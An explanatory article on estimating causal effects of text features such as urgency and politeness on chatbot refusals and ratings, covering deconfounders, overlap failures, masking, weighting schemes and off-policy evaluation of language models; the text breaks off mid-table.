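Suppose a writer model drafts requests to a chatbot, and a coin flip decides whether its instruction asks for an urgent or a neutral tone. The writer always complies, but it also mentions a deadline in 90% of the urgent requests and 5% of the neutral ones. In 1,000 requests, the expected numbers are:

| | Deadline | No deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 450 | 50 |
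| Neutral | 25 | 475 |

The urgent instruction has a propensity of 0.5 for every request, but the propensity of urgency itself is $450/475 = 0.947$ among requests with a deadline and $50/525 = 0.095$ among those without one.

The two propensities are used to estimate different effects. Suppose the chatbot refuses 10% of neutral requests that have no deadline, and that an urgent tone lowers the refusal rate by 1 percentage point and a deadline lowers it by 4. The chatbot then refuses 5.4% of the urgent requests and 9.8% of the neutral ones. The difference, −4.4 points, is the effect of instructing this writer to sound urgent. The urgent tone accounts for 1 point of the drop, and the additional deadlines account for the other 3.4.

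In *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2024) distinguish the natural effect of an attribute, which includes the effect of the text that usually accompanies it, from the isolated effect, which does not. According to Feldman and colleagues, a raw comparison gives the isolated effect if the rest of the text has the same distribution in both groups. Feldman and colleagues consider that condition unrealistic, even when they steer the language model writing the text through its internal features.

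To isolate the effect of urgency, the analyst has to compare requests with the same deadline status, using propensities of 0.947 for requests with a deadline and 0.095 for those without. The rare combinations then get large weights: 19 for each of the 25 neutral requests with a deadline, and 10.5 for each of the 50 urgent requests without one. The standard error is 3.2 points, compared with 1.7 for the effect of the instruction. Detecting the one-point effect of urgency with 80% probability would take about 81,000 requests, compared with about 1,100 for the effect of the instruction.

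A better design uses two coin flips, one to set the tone and one to decide whether to mention a deadline. If the writer follows both instructions, each combination has about 250 requests, the propensity of urgency is 0.5 with or without a deadline, and the standard error for the effect of urgency falls to 1.7 points. This solves the problem only for the features the analyst has thought of. The writer may also make urgent requests shorter or add exclamation marks to them.

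### Changing the writer

A different model, or the same model at another temperature, writes requests differently. Suppose a second writer mentions a deadline in 30% of urgent requests and 10% of neutral ones. The propensity of urgency is then 0.75 with a deadline and 0.44 without. The effect of the urgent instruction becomes −1.8 points, less than half the size of the earlier −4.4, even though the chatbot reacts to urgency and deadlines exactly as before.

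Even the isolated effect can depend on the writer, because the writer determines which texts the average covers. Suppose urgency lowers refusals by 3 points in requests with a deadline and has no effect in others. Deadlines appear in 47.5% of the first writer's requests and 20% of the second's, so the average effects are −1.4 and −0.6 points. Lin and colleagues therefore define the isolated effect relative to a chosen distribution of the surrounding text, and suggest using either the whole corpus or only the texts that have the attribute. Averaged over only the first writer's urgent requests, 90% of which have a deadline, the effect would be −2.7 points.

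### Imai and Nakamura's method

An analyst can adjust for deadlines only if they know that deadlines matter. *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Imai and Nakamura, 2026) proposes a method of adjusting for confounding features that nobody has listed. Its main example is whether a military background improves voters' ratings of political candidates.

The researcher randomly assigns each survey respondent a prompt, such as an instruction to write a politician's biography. A language model writes the text, the respondent rates it, and the researcher records whether the text mentions military service. The researcher also saves the model's hidden representation of the text, the internal numbers from which it computes its output. In the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, the last layer has 4,096 numbers for each token, and Imai and Nakamura use the ones for the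 final token. Because the method needs these numbers, it works only with open models. Researchers can also apply it to existing texts by having the model repeat them word for word.

Let $X$ be the text, $R$ its representation, $T$ the attribute and $U$ all other features of the text that affect the rating. The identification argument has four steps.

1. The prompts are random and affect the respondents only through the text, so the text a respondent receives is unrelated to that respondent's potential ratings.
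2. $T$ and $U$ are both functions of the text, and together they capture everything in it that affects the rating. Among texts with the same $U$, whether $T$ is present is therefore unrelated to the potential ratings.
3. The model decodes deterministically, for example at temperature 0, so $R$ determines the text and therefore $U$.
4. Some function of the representation, $f(R)$, must then contain all the confounding information. Imai and Nakamura call this a deconfounder.

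If $f(R)$ is such a function, the average potential rating is

$$\mathbb{E}[Y(t,U)] = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{E}(Y \mid T=t,\, f(R))\,\big].$$

The randomness here comes from the prompts and the respondents. Imai and Nakamura turn off token sampling because its noise could confound the treatment in unknown ways.

The argument also needs separability, meaning that an editor could change $T$ without changing $U$. Two small sets of sentences illustrate this. In the first, $T$ is a male pronoun and $U$ is whether the person is a lawyer or a doctor. The two are correlated, but "He is a lawyer" can become "She is a lawyer", so they are separable. In the second, $T$ is the title "Mr." and $U$ is a male pronoun. Changing "Mrs." to "Mr." in "Mrs. Park loves her children" also requires changing "her" to "his", so they are not separable. Urgency and deadlines are strongly correlated but separable,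 because an urgent request need not mention a deadline. Urgency and "a sense of time pressure" are probably not separable.

Fitting the propensity directly on $R$ leaves no overlap. The representation determines the text and therefore $T$, so the propensity given $R$ is 0 or 1 for every text. The deconfounder avoids this by leaving out information that matters only because it reveals the treatment.

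In each round of cross-fitting, the researcher trains a neural network on half of the training data to predict the ratings. A shared layer turns $R$ into $f(R)$, and two branches predict the rating with and without the attribute. The researcher then uses the other half to fit a model of the propensity of $T$ given $f(R)$, and puts both models' predictions into the AIPW formula.

The shared layer learns only from the ratings. Some earlier methods also train theirs to predict the treatment, which puts information about the treatment back into the representation. The usual $n^{-1/4}$ convergence rate condition applies to the deconfounder as well as to the two nuisance functions.

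However, the training step does not enforce separability. Suppose military service adds 5 points to every rating. The shared layer could output the predicted rating, including those 5 points, and both branches could copy it. The predictions would be as accurate as possible, but the branches would never differ, so the estimated effect would be zero. The AIPW correction would not help, because accurate predictions leave residuals that average zero. The theorem excludes this solution because $f(R)$ would depend on $T$, but the network's training loss does not exclude it.

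Imai and Nakamura recommend checking whether the estimated propensities are close to 0 or 1. That check can miss the failure just described, because biographies with and without military service can have the same predicted rating. They also suggest a more direct test of editing only the treatment in each text, collecting new ratings, and seeing whether the estimate stays the same.

### Simulated ratings of Llama 3 biographies

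To test the method, Imai and Nakamura had Llama 3 write 4,000 biographies of invented politicians. A biography counted as treated if it contained "military", "veteran" or "army". The simulated ratings followed

$$Y = 10\,T + 10\,T h_1 - c\,h_1 - c\,h_2 + \text{noise},$$

where $h_1$ marks a topic about politics and education and $h_2$ is a sentiment score from −1 to 1. The estimators had no access to either. The constant $c$ was 50, 100 or 1,000 for weak, moderate and strong confounding, and the true average effect was between 10 and 20. In a second set of simulations, the treatment and $h_1$ were two topics that shared most of their key words, which probably violates separability.

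The table compares the method with the raw difference in means over 200 trials. The root mean squared error (RMSE) measures the typical size of the total error.

| Setting | Method: bias | Method: RMSE | Method: coverage | Raw difference: bias | Raw difference: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separable, weak | −0.33 | 1.06 | 94% | 3.61 | 0% |
| Separable, moderate | −1.07 | 2.72 | 95% | 7.95 | 0% |
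| Separable, strong | −14.6 | 36.9 | 88% | 86.0 | 0% |
| Not separable, weak | 3.23 | 3.27 | 0% | 2.20 | 3% |
| Not separable, moderate | 6.70 | 6.76 | 0% | 4.39 | 0% |
| Not separable, strong | 76.3 | 76.7 | 0% | 44.0 | 0% |

With separable features and weak or moderate confounding, the method removes most of the bias and its intervals are reliable. With strong confounding, coverage is still 88%, but the intervals average 113 points wide, too wide to be useful for an effect of less than 20. An earlier method based on BERT, an older language model, did much worse in that setting, with a bias of 208 and coverage of 26%.

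When separability fails, the method is worse than no adjustment because its estimate is more biased than the raw difference and its intervals are narrower. The estimated propensities of the untreated biographies were close to zero in these simulations, so an analyst who plotted them would have seen a warning sign.

All the trials used the same biographies and changed only the noise in the ratings, so the coverage figures do not reflect the variation that generating new texts would add.

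### Military background and voters' ratings

Imai and Nakamura then applied the method to real ratings from an experiment by Christian Fong and Justin Grimmer. In that study, 1,886 people each rated up to four biographies of congressional candidates on a scale from 0 to 100. The 1,246 biographies came from Wikipedia, and Imai and Nakamura had Llama 3 repeat each one to produce a representation of it. Of 5,291 ratings, 362 were of biographies that contained one of the military keywords.

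The estimated effect of a military background is 4.85 points, with a 95% interval of 1.90 to 8.58. The method's formula gives an interval centred on the estimate, but this one is centred on 5.24, so one of the three numbers is probably a misprint. The interval excludes zero whichever number is wrong. The BERT-based version of debiased machine learning estimates the effect at an implausible 45.7 points.

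The interval may still be too narrow. The analysis treats the 5,291 ratings as independent, but each biography received about four ratings. If biographies with military keywords were rated as often as the others, their 362 ratings come from only about 85 texts. Random splitting can also put ratings of the same biography in both the training data and the held-out data. The keywords are also a rough measure of military service, since they would include a candidate who sat on a military affairs committee.

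A second application has a better benchmark because Fong and Grimmer had assembled its texts about the Hong Kong protests from randomly chosen passages, so an ordinary regression on the features gives a credible estimate. The regression estimated that mentioning American commitments to Hong Kong raised support for the protesters by 5.2 points in 2019 and 2.7 in 2020. Imai and Nakamura's method gave 6.2 and 2.0 without using the list of other features. The agreement is encouraging, but this is an easy case for the method because texts assembled from independent passages have separable features by design.

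### When the reader is also a model

In both applications, people supplied the outcomes. Much of the method still applies if a second language model reads the texts and the outcome is its refusal or rating, but the sample is structured differently because a single model can read every text many times in fresh conversations. There is then no population of respondents and no need to assign texts to them at random, and the estimate describes one model with one set of settings.

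Collecting new outcomes for edited texts costs much less with a model than with people, so the direct test of separability is practical. If the edits succeed, the analyst can average the paired differences and may not need a deconfounder.

A model may also react to more features of a text than a person does. The method assumes that $U$ has far fewer dimensions than the text, which is plausible for voters who skim a biography but less so for language models, because a paraphrase often changed the answers in tests by Yang and colleagues. If exact wording matters that much, a small deconfounder will miss part of the confounding, and a large one is more likely to reveal the treatment.

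If the same model writes a request and then reads it in the same conversation, the instruction to sound urgent is still in its context and can affect the response directly. This invalidates the first step of the identification argument. Starting a new conversation that contains only the finished text fixes the problem.

The hidden representation is a harder problem. A model computes its next token from its last hidden state, so if the reader and the writer share weights, the saved representation may contain much of the reader's answer. The network could then easily learn a degenerate solution in which the deconfounder is the predicted outcome and the estimated effect is close to zero. Having a different model repeat the texts, and taking the representation from that model, would probably reduce this risk.

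Using the same model to label the texts as urgent or neutral also changes the treatment. If the model mistakes a blunt request for an urgent one, it will probably also respond as if the request were urgent, so the estimate describes the effect of urgency as this model perceives it. Imai and Nakamura's extension for perceived attributes uses the actual attribute as an instrument, a variable that affects the outcome only through the perception. It estimates the effect for readers who perceive the attribute only when it is present. Asking people about their perception before measuring the outcome can influence the outcome, but an analyst can avoid this with a model by asking in a separate conversation.

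A model that reads its own texts sees only wording that it was likely to produce, and it may react differently to urgent requests from other writers. Testing two readers on texts from each of two writers would show how much the effect depends on the pairing.

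## Overlap failures when text reveals the treatment

In a log of real prompts, users chose the tone, so an analyst has to adjust for everything else that differs between polite and blunt prompts and affects refusals. Topic is one such difference, and length, detail and the user's expertise may be others, but nobody has a complete list. An analyst can instead adjust for an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that a language model computes to represent the whole text. But a good embedding also encodes the word "please", so a propensity model that uses the embedding can predict the tone almost perfectly, with estimates close to 0 or 1.

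Feldman and colleagues found that embeddings from three different models predicted the treatment almost perfectly in held-out texts. They had kept only the texts in the top and bottom fifths for the feature they studied, which made prediction easier. An embedding can predict the treatment even if each of its numbers differs only slightly between the groups, because small differences add up. *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) derives how similar two groups must be for overlap to hold. Suppose half of the units receive the treatment and every propensity is between 0.1 and 0.9. The paper's formula then limits the average difference between the groups to 0.84 standard deviations across 10 uncorrelated covariates, and to 0.10 across 768.

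### Real failures and failures of the representation

Sometimes overlap does fail. A prompt that consists only of a pasted error message has no polite version, because any polite wording would make it a different kind of prompt. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) mentions a "philosophic difficulty" in thinking about the missing potential outcome when the propensity is 0 or 1. In a milder case, a polite request on some topic could exist, but nobody has written one. The effect is then well defined, but the analyst needs new data to estimate it.

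An embedding can make overlap fail even when the texts overlap. The original politeness log has 100 polite and 300 blunt prompts on sensitive topics, so the propensity for politeness given a sensitive topic is 0.25. If the analyst adds the presence of "please" to the covariates, the propensity becomes 1 for the polite prompts and 0 for the blunt ones. The log still contains everything needed to estimate the effect, but polite and blunt prompts no longer share any covariate values at which to compare them.

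### What poor overlap costs

Real scarcity makes estimates noisy. For the average refusal rate under polite wording, the part of the squared standard error that comes from outcome noise is

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\text{Var}(Y(1)\mid X)}{e(X)}\right].$$

The refusal rates for polite prompts are 0.50 on sensitive topics and 0.10 on benign ones, which gives variances of 0.25 and 0.09. With 1,000 prompts and the original propensities, the standard error is

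$$\sqrt{\frac{0.4 \times 0.25/0.25 + 0.6 \times 0.09/0.75}{1000}} \approx 0.022.$$

If the propensity on sensitive topics falls from 0.25 to 0.01, the first term rises from 0.4 to 10 and the standard error rises to 0.100. About four polite prompts represent all 400 sensitive ones, and one more refusal among those four moves the estimate by 10 percentage points. The analyst would need about 21,000 prompts to get back the original precision.

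A failure of the representation can have the opposite symptom, with nearly every weight close to 1. This happens when the propensity model recognises every prompt as polite or blunt, and so gives each one a probability near 1 of being the type it is. Large weights appear only when the model confidently misclassifies a prompt. With nearly equal weights, the weighted averages are close to the raw averages, so the estimate returns to the confounded difference of −0.294. Its standard error is only 0.029, which can make it look reliable. AIPW does no better than its outcome model here, because its correction uses almost unweighted residuals, which add up to roughly zero.

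### Adjusting for predicted outcomes

Gui and Veitch (2022) proposed an early solution in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*. They call the violation apparent because it disappears once the analyst discards the parts of the text that reflect only the treatment. In their method, the analyst adjusts for just two numbers per text:

$$\eta(X) = \big(Q(0,X),\, Q(1,X)\big),$$

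where $Q(a,X)$ is the expected outcome under treatment $a$. Two prompts with the same pair of predictions count as comparable, however different their wording. Imai and Nakamura's deconfounder later followed a similar logic.

Gui and Veitch get these numbers by training DistilBERT, a small language model, with a separate output for each treatment. They then fit the propensity on the two predictions and combine the predictions and propensity in a doubly robust formula. The estimand is the effect among treated texts, with the parts of the text that depend on its other features held fixed.

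The propensity model is easy to fit because it has only two inputs, and the intervals are valid in large samples if the outcome model's error shrinks faster than $n^{-1/4}$. But the method loses much of its double robustness, because a confounder that the outcome model misses never reaches the propensity model, so both can be wrong together. The method also has to extrapolate, because the output for blunt prompts is trained only on blunt prompts but must also make predictions for polite ones.

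Gui and Veitch tested the method on 10,685 Amazon reviews of music products, with simulated outcomes. The treatment was a five-star rating rather than one or two stars, and the confounder was whether the product was a CD. Across eight settings, the method's nominal 95% intervals contained the true effect 57% to 87% of the time. Intervals from the outcome model alone contained it at most 2% of the time.

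They also applied the method to consumer complaints filed with a US financial regulator. Polite complaints were 3.8 percentage points less likely to receive a response within 15 days, but after adjustment, politeness raised the probability by 20 points. The interval is 17 to 23 points, though coverage in the simulations suggests that it is too narrow.

### A bound on overlap

The more accurately anyone can predict the treatment from a representation, the less overlap it leaves. Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky (2026) make this precise in *The Confounder Trap*. Let $e_b$ be the propensity given a representation $b$, and let $R_b$ be the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve when predicting the treatment from $b$. For any margin $\alpha$ below one half,

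$$P\big(\alpha \le e_b \le 1-\alpha\big) \le \frac{R_b}{\alpha}.$$

The inequality holds because even the best classifier errs with probability at least $\alpha$ on each text inside the band. If the overall error rate is low, few texts can be inside it. For example, if a classifier mislabels 1% of held-out texts, at most about 10% of texts can have propensities between 0.1 and 0.9. D'Amour and colleagues had proved the same inequality in 2017.

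The bound works in only one direction, because a high error rate may just mean that the classifier is weak. A low error rate is not always caused by the representation, since true confounders also predict the treatment. In the original politeness log, a classifier given only the topic misclassifies 25% of prompts, and one also given "please" misclassifies none. That drop comes from information that adjustment should leave out, but in real data nobody knows what the error rate would be with the confounders alone.

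### Deleting the words that define the treatment

Neubrander and colleagues mask those words, meaning they remove them before computing the representation. If the remaining text contains no information about the treatment beyond what the true confounders provide, the propensity given the masked text is an average of the true propensities, so it cannot be more extreme than they are. This guarantees overlap, but ignorability still requires the masked text to contain the confounders.

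They tested masking with a topic model, which describes each document by the share of its words that belongs to each topic. One of the 20 topics in the simulated documents held the treatment words, one held the control words, and the other 18 were possible confounders. They ran 1,000 simulations with a true effect of 0.5. The next table gives the results for AIPW, with propensities limited to between 0.1 and 0.9.

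| Adjustment | Propensities outside 0.1–0.9 | Bias | Variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.110 | 0.00258 | 0.01462 |
| All 20 topics | 99.98% | 0.020 | 0.00658 | 0.00697 |
| Masked text | 1.7% | 0.009 | 0.00293 | 0.00300 |
| All treatment signal erased | 0.02% | 0.110 | 0.00258 | 0.01462 |

Masking cut the squared error by more than half, mostly by reducing the variance. AIPW with all 20 topics still removed most of the bias because its linear outcome model was correct in these simulations. Inverse weighting uses no outcome model, and its squared error of 0.01464 was as bad as making no adjustment. Masking did not help in one of the other simulated settings, where AIPW with the full text already had a very small error.

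The last row of the table comes from LEACE, a method that removes everything a linear model could use to predict the treatment. Overlap is nearly perfect, but the estimate is the same as the unadjusted one because LEACE also erases the confounders, which predict the treatment by definition.

The same danger affects Feldman and colleagues' remedy of predicting each number in the embedding from the treatment and keeping only the residual. With a binary treatment, this amounts to subtracting each group's average, which removes any difference in average topic along with the treatment. They prove that the bias is at most $2L\delta$, where $\delta$ measures how much the other text features still differ between treated and control texts with the same controls, and $L$ measures how sharply the outcome responds to those features. Neither quantity is observable. In their simulations, the method had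 much less bias than adjusting for the full embedding, but the simulated outcomes depended on the residuals themselves, so the simulations could not include any confounding that the subtraction removes.

### Amazon reviews and the limits of word lists

Neubrander and colleagues also tried masking on about 13,500 Amazon products, using real review text and simulated outcomes. The treatment was whether a product's reviews used only positive or only negative words from a published list. During training, they replaced these words with a blank marker and penalized propensities below 0.1 or above 0.9. They then applied the trained network to the original text, because the number of blanks can reveal the treatment. The table shows the mean squared error over 100 simulations per setting.

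| Outcome and confounding | Unadjusted | Gui and Veitch, trimmed | Gui and Veitch, capped | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no, weak | 0.0230 | 0.0239 | 0.0363 | 0.0038 |
| Yes/no, strong | 0.0553 | 0.0280 | 0.0436 | 0.0115 |
| Continuous, weak | 0.3669 | 0.0336 | 0.0248 | 0.0195 |
| Continuous, strong | 1.1238 | 0.0615 | 0.0422 | 0.0442 |

Masking had the lowest error in three of the four settings. It kept 87% to 98% of propensities inside the band, compared with 2% to 6% for Gui and Veitch's method. But the comparison favours masking in two ways. The researchers extracted the simulated confounders from the masked text, so the deleted words could not contain any confounding. They also replaced Gui and Veitch's propensity model with a random forest, which can return exactly 0 or 1. The masking estimate in these tests is an outcome regression, so it has no doubly robust correction.

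Word lists work better for sentiment than for politeness. Deleting "please" from "Please could you possibly help" leaves an obviously polite sentence, and a list long enough to catch every cue would delete content the analyst needs for adjustment. Without a list, the analyst can use the penalty alone. This was more accurate than the unadjusted estimate in all four Amazon settings, but it was less accurate than the full method in three and is not guaranteed to preserve overlap.

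With masking, the estimated effect of hedged language on timely responses to real consumer complaints was −0.6 percentage points, with an interval from −3.5 to 2.3. This null result is hard to interpret because the researchers had paired each complaint that was answered late with the most similar one answered on time. Similar texts tend to hedge to a similar degree, so the pairing can push the estimate towards zero.

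### Reading a propensity histogram

The first step is to plot the held-out propensities separately for treated and control texts. Spikes at 0 and 1 mean that the model can distinguish the groups, but the plot doesn't show whether this is due to the texts or the representation. The analyst can then mask the obvious cues and refit the model. If the spikes disappear, the representation was probably the cause. If they remain, the analyst should read some of the texts and consider whether an editor could write versions with the opposite treatment.

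A good-looking histogram of propensities is weak evidence by itself that an estimate is accurate. In the Amazon setting with yes-or-no outcomes and strong confounding, the penalty raised the share of propensities inside the band from 26.5% to 97.7%, but it also raised the bias from 5 to 10 percentage points because it suppressed information about the confounders.

### Trimming, capping and overlap weights

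When scarcity is real, the analyst can drop part of the population, accept some bias, or collect more data. The next table compares these options for the log in which sensitive prompts have a 0.01 chance of being polite. To make the differences visible, suppose blunt sensitive prompts now have a refusal rate of 0.70, so that politeness lowers the refusal rate by 0.20 on sensitive topics and by 0.10 on benign ones. The standard errors include only outcome noise.

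| Method | Prompts in the average | True effect for those prompts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | Whole log | −0.140 | 0.103 |
| Trimming to 0.1–0.9 | Benign only | −0.100 | 0.036 |
| Overlap weights | 97% benign | −0.103 | 0.035 |
| Effect among polite prompts | 99% benign | −0.101 | 0.035 |
| Capping at 0.1 and 0.9 | Whole log | −0.140 | 0.026, with possible bias |

Trimming drops every unit whose propensity is outside a chosen range, so the estimand becomes the average effect among the remaining units and depends on the cutoff. Li, Morgan and Zaslavsky (2016), in *Balancing Covariates via Propensity Score Weighting*, cite an example where a cutoff of 0.1 removed 90% of the sample. If an embedding caused the extreme propensities, the remaining texts are those whose treatment is hard to predict from that embedding, and another embedding would leave a different population.

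Capping, also called truncation or winsorizing, keeps every unit but replaces extreme propensities with the nearest limit. The intended estimand stays the same, but the propensities are deliberately wrong. In the example, sensitive prompts make up 6% of the weighted polite group and 42% of the weighted blunt group, so weighting alone leaves confounding by topic. AIPW avoids bias only if its outcome model is right. Suppose the model predicts a refusal rate of 0.10 for polite sensitive prompts when the true rate is 0.50. Correct weights would remove the whole error, but the capped weights remove only a tenth of it, and the estimated refusal rate for polite prompts is 0.116 instead of 0.26. In the Amazon tests with yes-or-no outcomes and weak confounding, capping propensities in Gui and Veitch's estimator instead of trimming cut the variance from 0.021 to 0.008 but raised the bias from 0.05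 to 0.17.

Overlap weights avoid a sharp cutoff by giving each treated unit the weight $1-e(X)$ and each control unit the weight $e(X)$, so a unit counts in proportion to its chance of receiving the other treatment. The target is the average effect weighted by $e(X)(1-e(X))$, which the partially linear estimator also converges to. Li and colleagues prove that, if the outcome noise has the same variance everywhere, these weights give the smallest large-sample variance of any weights that balance the two groups. If a representation predicts the treatment perfectly, every overlap weight is zero, which makes the failure easy to detect.

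Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What is Overlap Weighting, How Has it Evolved, and When to Use*, recommend overlap weighting for "partial but nonzero overlap". They also describe an augmented version that is consistent if either the propensity model or the outcome model is correct. But the propensity score also defines the target population. If the propensity model is wrong and the outcome model is correct, the estimate is still a valid average effect, but it may cover a different mix of prompts from the one intended.

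Estimating the effect among treated units requires less overlap than estimating the effect for everyone, because only the treated (polite) prompts need comparable blunt ones. Lin and colleagues suggest estimating this effect for text when overlap is poor. In the example, it is nearly useless for learning about sensitive topics, since only about 4 of the 454 polite prompts are sensitive.

Another approach keeps the original question but relies more on modelling. *Overlap-Adaptive Regularization for Conditional Average Treatment Effect Estimation* (Melnychuk, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) estimates how the effect varies with the covariates and forces the fitted effect to be smoother where overlap is low. This stabilises predictions for rare combinations by borrowing from common ones, so it introduces bias if the effect differs between them.

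### Collecting the missing texts

If the original model is still available, the analyst can create the missing prompts. Rewriting 96 blunt sensitive prompts politely would bring the number of polite ones from 4 to 100 and the standard error back to about 0.022, provided the model responds to the rewrites as it does to naturally polite prompts. *Estimating Causal Effects of Text Interventions Leveraging LLMs* (2024) uses language-model rewrites this way when one treatment group is missing altogether, but warns that biases in the generated text can affect whether a rewrite isolates the intended attribute. If a rewrite changes other attributes too, the estimand becomes the effect of the rewriting procedure.

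Feldman and colleagues build overlap into the design by generating 25 versions of each base text with different strengths of the target feature. They keep only base texts that produce at least one treated and one control version, and weight the versions so that each base text counts equally in both groups. This removes differences between the groups that come from the base texts, but not the side effects of changing the feature. The average covers only the base texts they keep, which may exclude those where the attribute is hardest to change.

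## Estimating a new model's behavior from another model's logs

Generating the missing texts helps only if the analyst can also collect outcomes for them. Suppose a company replaces its chatbot. It has a year of user-rated conversations with the old model and wants to know how those users would have rated the new model's answers to the same questions, but it can't go back and ask them. Off-policy evaluation means estimating one policy's results from data that another policy produced.

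The treatment is now the whole response. The old model is the logging policy, $\pi_0$, and the new one is the target policy, $\pi$. If $\mu(x,r)$ is the average outcome when prompt $x$ gets response $r$, the estimand is

$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_r \pi(r \mid x)\,\mu(x,r)\Big].$$

Ignorability holds if the log keeps everything the old model read, so the difficulty is overlap.

### The estimator for whole responses

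The importance ratio of a stored response is the new model's probability of writing it divided by the old model's:

$$w_i = \frac{\pi(r_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_0(r_i \mid x_i)}.$$

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, which users rate from 0 to 1.

| Response | Old model's probability | New model's probability | Ratio | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
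| Partial answer | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Full answer | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.9 |

The old model's average rating is 0.39 and the new model's would be 0.64. Multiplying each logged rating by its ratio and averaging the results gives $0.5 \times 0.4 \times 0.2 + 0.4 \times 0.75 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 5 \times 0.9 = 0.64$, so the old model's log is enough to find the new model's average. Self-normalised weighting divides by the sum of the ratios instead of the number of responses, which keeps the estimate within the range of the ratings.

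The doubly robust version adds an outcome model $\hat q(x,r)$ that predicts the rating from the prompt and response:

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\sum_r \pi(r \mid x_i)\,\hat q(x_i,r) + w_i\,\big(Y_i - \hat q(x_i,r_i)\big)\Big].$$

If the outcome model predicts 0.5 for every response, the first term is 0.5. The weighted residuals are −0.06 for refusals, 0 for partial answers and 0.20 for full answers. Adding these to the first term gives an estimate of 0.64. As with AIPW for prompts, the estimate would also be right if the outcome model were correct, even if the ratios were wrong.

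With real text, there are too many possible responses to compute the inner sum, so the analyst draws one or more responses per prompt from the new model and averages their predicted ratings. This requires running the new model. The log provides only the correction, which is useful when people have rated the old responses but not the new ones.

The effective sample size measures how much information the weighting loses:

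$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

In the example it is about 36% of the log, so 1,000 logged ratings are worth about 357 equally weighted ones.

### Scoring a stored response under another model

The old model's probabilities may be in the log, but the new model never wrote the stored responses. Teacher forcing finds out how likely it would have been to write them. The software gives the new model the prompt and the stored response, and at each position reads the probability that the model assigns to the next stored token. The logarithm of the ratio is then a sum over tokens:

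$$\log w = \sum_t \big[\log p_\pi(r_t \mid x, r_{<t}) - \log p_{\pi_0}(r_t \mid x, r_{<t})\big].$$

A service may return probabilities for its own model's responses but not for text that the user supplies. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not offer the latter, called teacher forcing, for their chat models. Among companies that host open-weight models, it found only one, Fireworks AI, that did so reliably.

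Small mismatches in tokenization or formatting can make the ratio wrong, so the analyst has to use each model's own tokenizer and the same formatting around the user's message as when the model was running. Landesberg and Narayan recommend checking that a repeated request returns the same log-probability. They also recommend checking that the log-probability of the prompt and response together equals that of the prompt plus that of the response given the prompt.

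The probabilities must also be computed at the settings used for sampling. Landesberg and Narayan treat their probabilities as exact because they sampled without truncation. But they sampled at temperature 0.7, so probabilities reported at temperature 1 would be wrong.

### How ratios fail with length

Suppose the two models' log-probabilities differ by an average of 0.05 nats (natural-log units) per token on the new model's own responses. A token is then typically only about 5% more probable under the new model. Over 200 tokens the differences add up to 10 nats, so a typical response from the new model is about $e^{10} \approx 22{,}000$ times more probable under the new model than under the old one.

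If the log ratios are normally distributed, which is a reasonable approximation for a sum over many tokens, the total divergence determines the effective sample size.

| Tokens in the response | Total divergence (nats) | Typical ratio on the new model's responses | Logged responses worth one response from the new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 2.7 | 7 |
| 50 | 2.5 | 12 | 148 |
| 100 | 5 | 148 | 22,000 |
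| 200 | 10 | 22,000 | 485 million |

Most logged responses instead have very small ratios. *Advantage Matching* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) notes that ratios usually shrink with length on text that the sampling policy wrote, because most of its tokens are less probable under the other policy. For 200-token responses, the typical logged ratio is about 1/22,000. The ratios still average 1 in theory, but only because a few rare responses have enormous ratios. In this example, one in 5,000 logged responses has a ratio above about 340, but such responses make up 82% of the new model's output.

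In a typical log, the average ratio is therefore far below 1, so the doubly robust correction nearly vanishes and the estimate keeps the outcome model's error. Occasionally, a log contains a response with a huge ratio, which dominates the estimate. *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) proves a version of this result, with lower bounds on the error and the variance.

The problem is worse for agents, which act over many turns. In *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) measured log ratios on four kinds of task, including web shopping and household chores in a text-based world. The largest on each task ranged from 18 to 35 nats, and 35 nats is a ratio of about $10^{15}$. They also made better and worse versions of each agent by mixing in random actions, ran them in the real environments, and checked whether estimates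 from logs ranked them correctly. A rank correlation of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0 is no better than chance. Over six settings, the correlation averaged −0.15 for the doubly robust estimator and −0.61 for importance weighting, even though both had the logging model's token probabilities.

Liu and colleagues propose learning a simulator of the environment from the logs and running the new agent in it. Their method averaged 0.82, but five of the six settings had only five versions to rank, and the 95% interval for one of those five runs from −0.91 to 1.00. The method also replaces error in the ratios with error in the simulator, and the simulator's error can accumulate from step to step.

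### Thirteen estimators and five policies

Landesberg and Narayan expected doubly robust estimation to perform best when they tested it on single responses. They took 5,000 opening prompts from Arena and kept the 4,961 for which teacher forcing worked. Five policies answered every prompt:

- **Base:** Llama 3.3 70B, the logging policy.
- **Clone:** the same model and settings with a different random seed.
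- **Premium:** the larger Llama 3.1 405B.
- **Modified prompt:** the base model with different hidden instructions.
- **Unhelpful:** the base model with instructions to confuse and mislead the user.

GPT-5 scored every response for quality, and the researchers treated its scores as the truth. The judge was GPT-4.1 nano, a much cheaper model. All but one of the 13 estimators calibrated the judge on a sample of GPT-5's scores. Some also adjusted for response length, because judges tend to give long responses higher scores. The researchers ran each estimator 1,250 times with different sample sizes and shares of GPT-5 scores. The table shows how often selected estimators put a pair of policies in the right order, where guessing would be right half the time.

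| Estimator | Needs new responses | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Self-normalised weighting | No | 38.3% |
| Weighting with stabilised ratios | No | 47.1% |
| Doubly robust, raw ratios | Yes | 78.3% |
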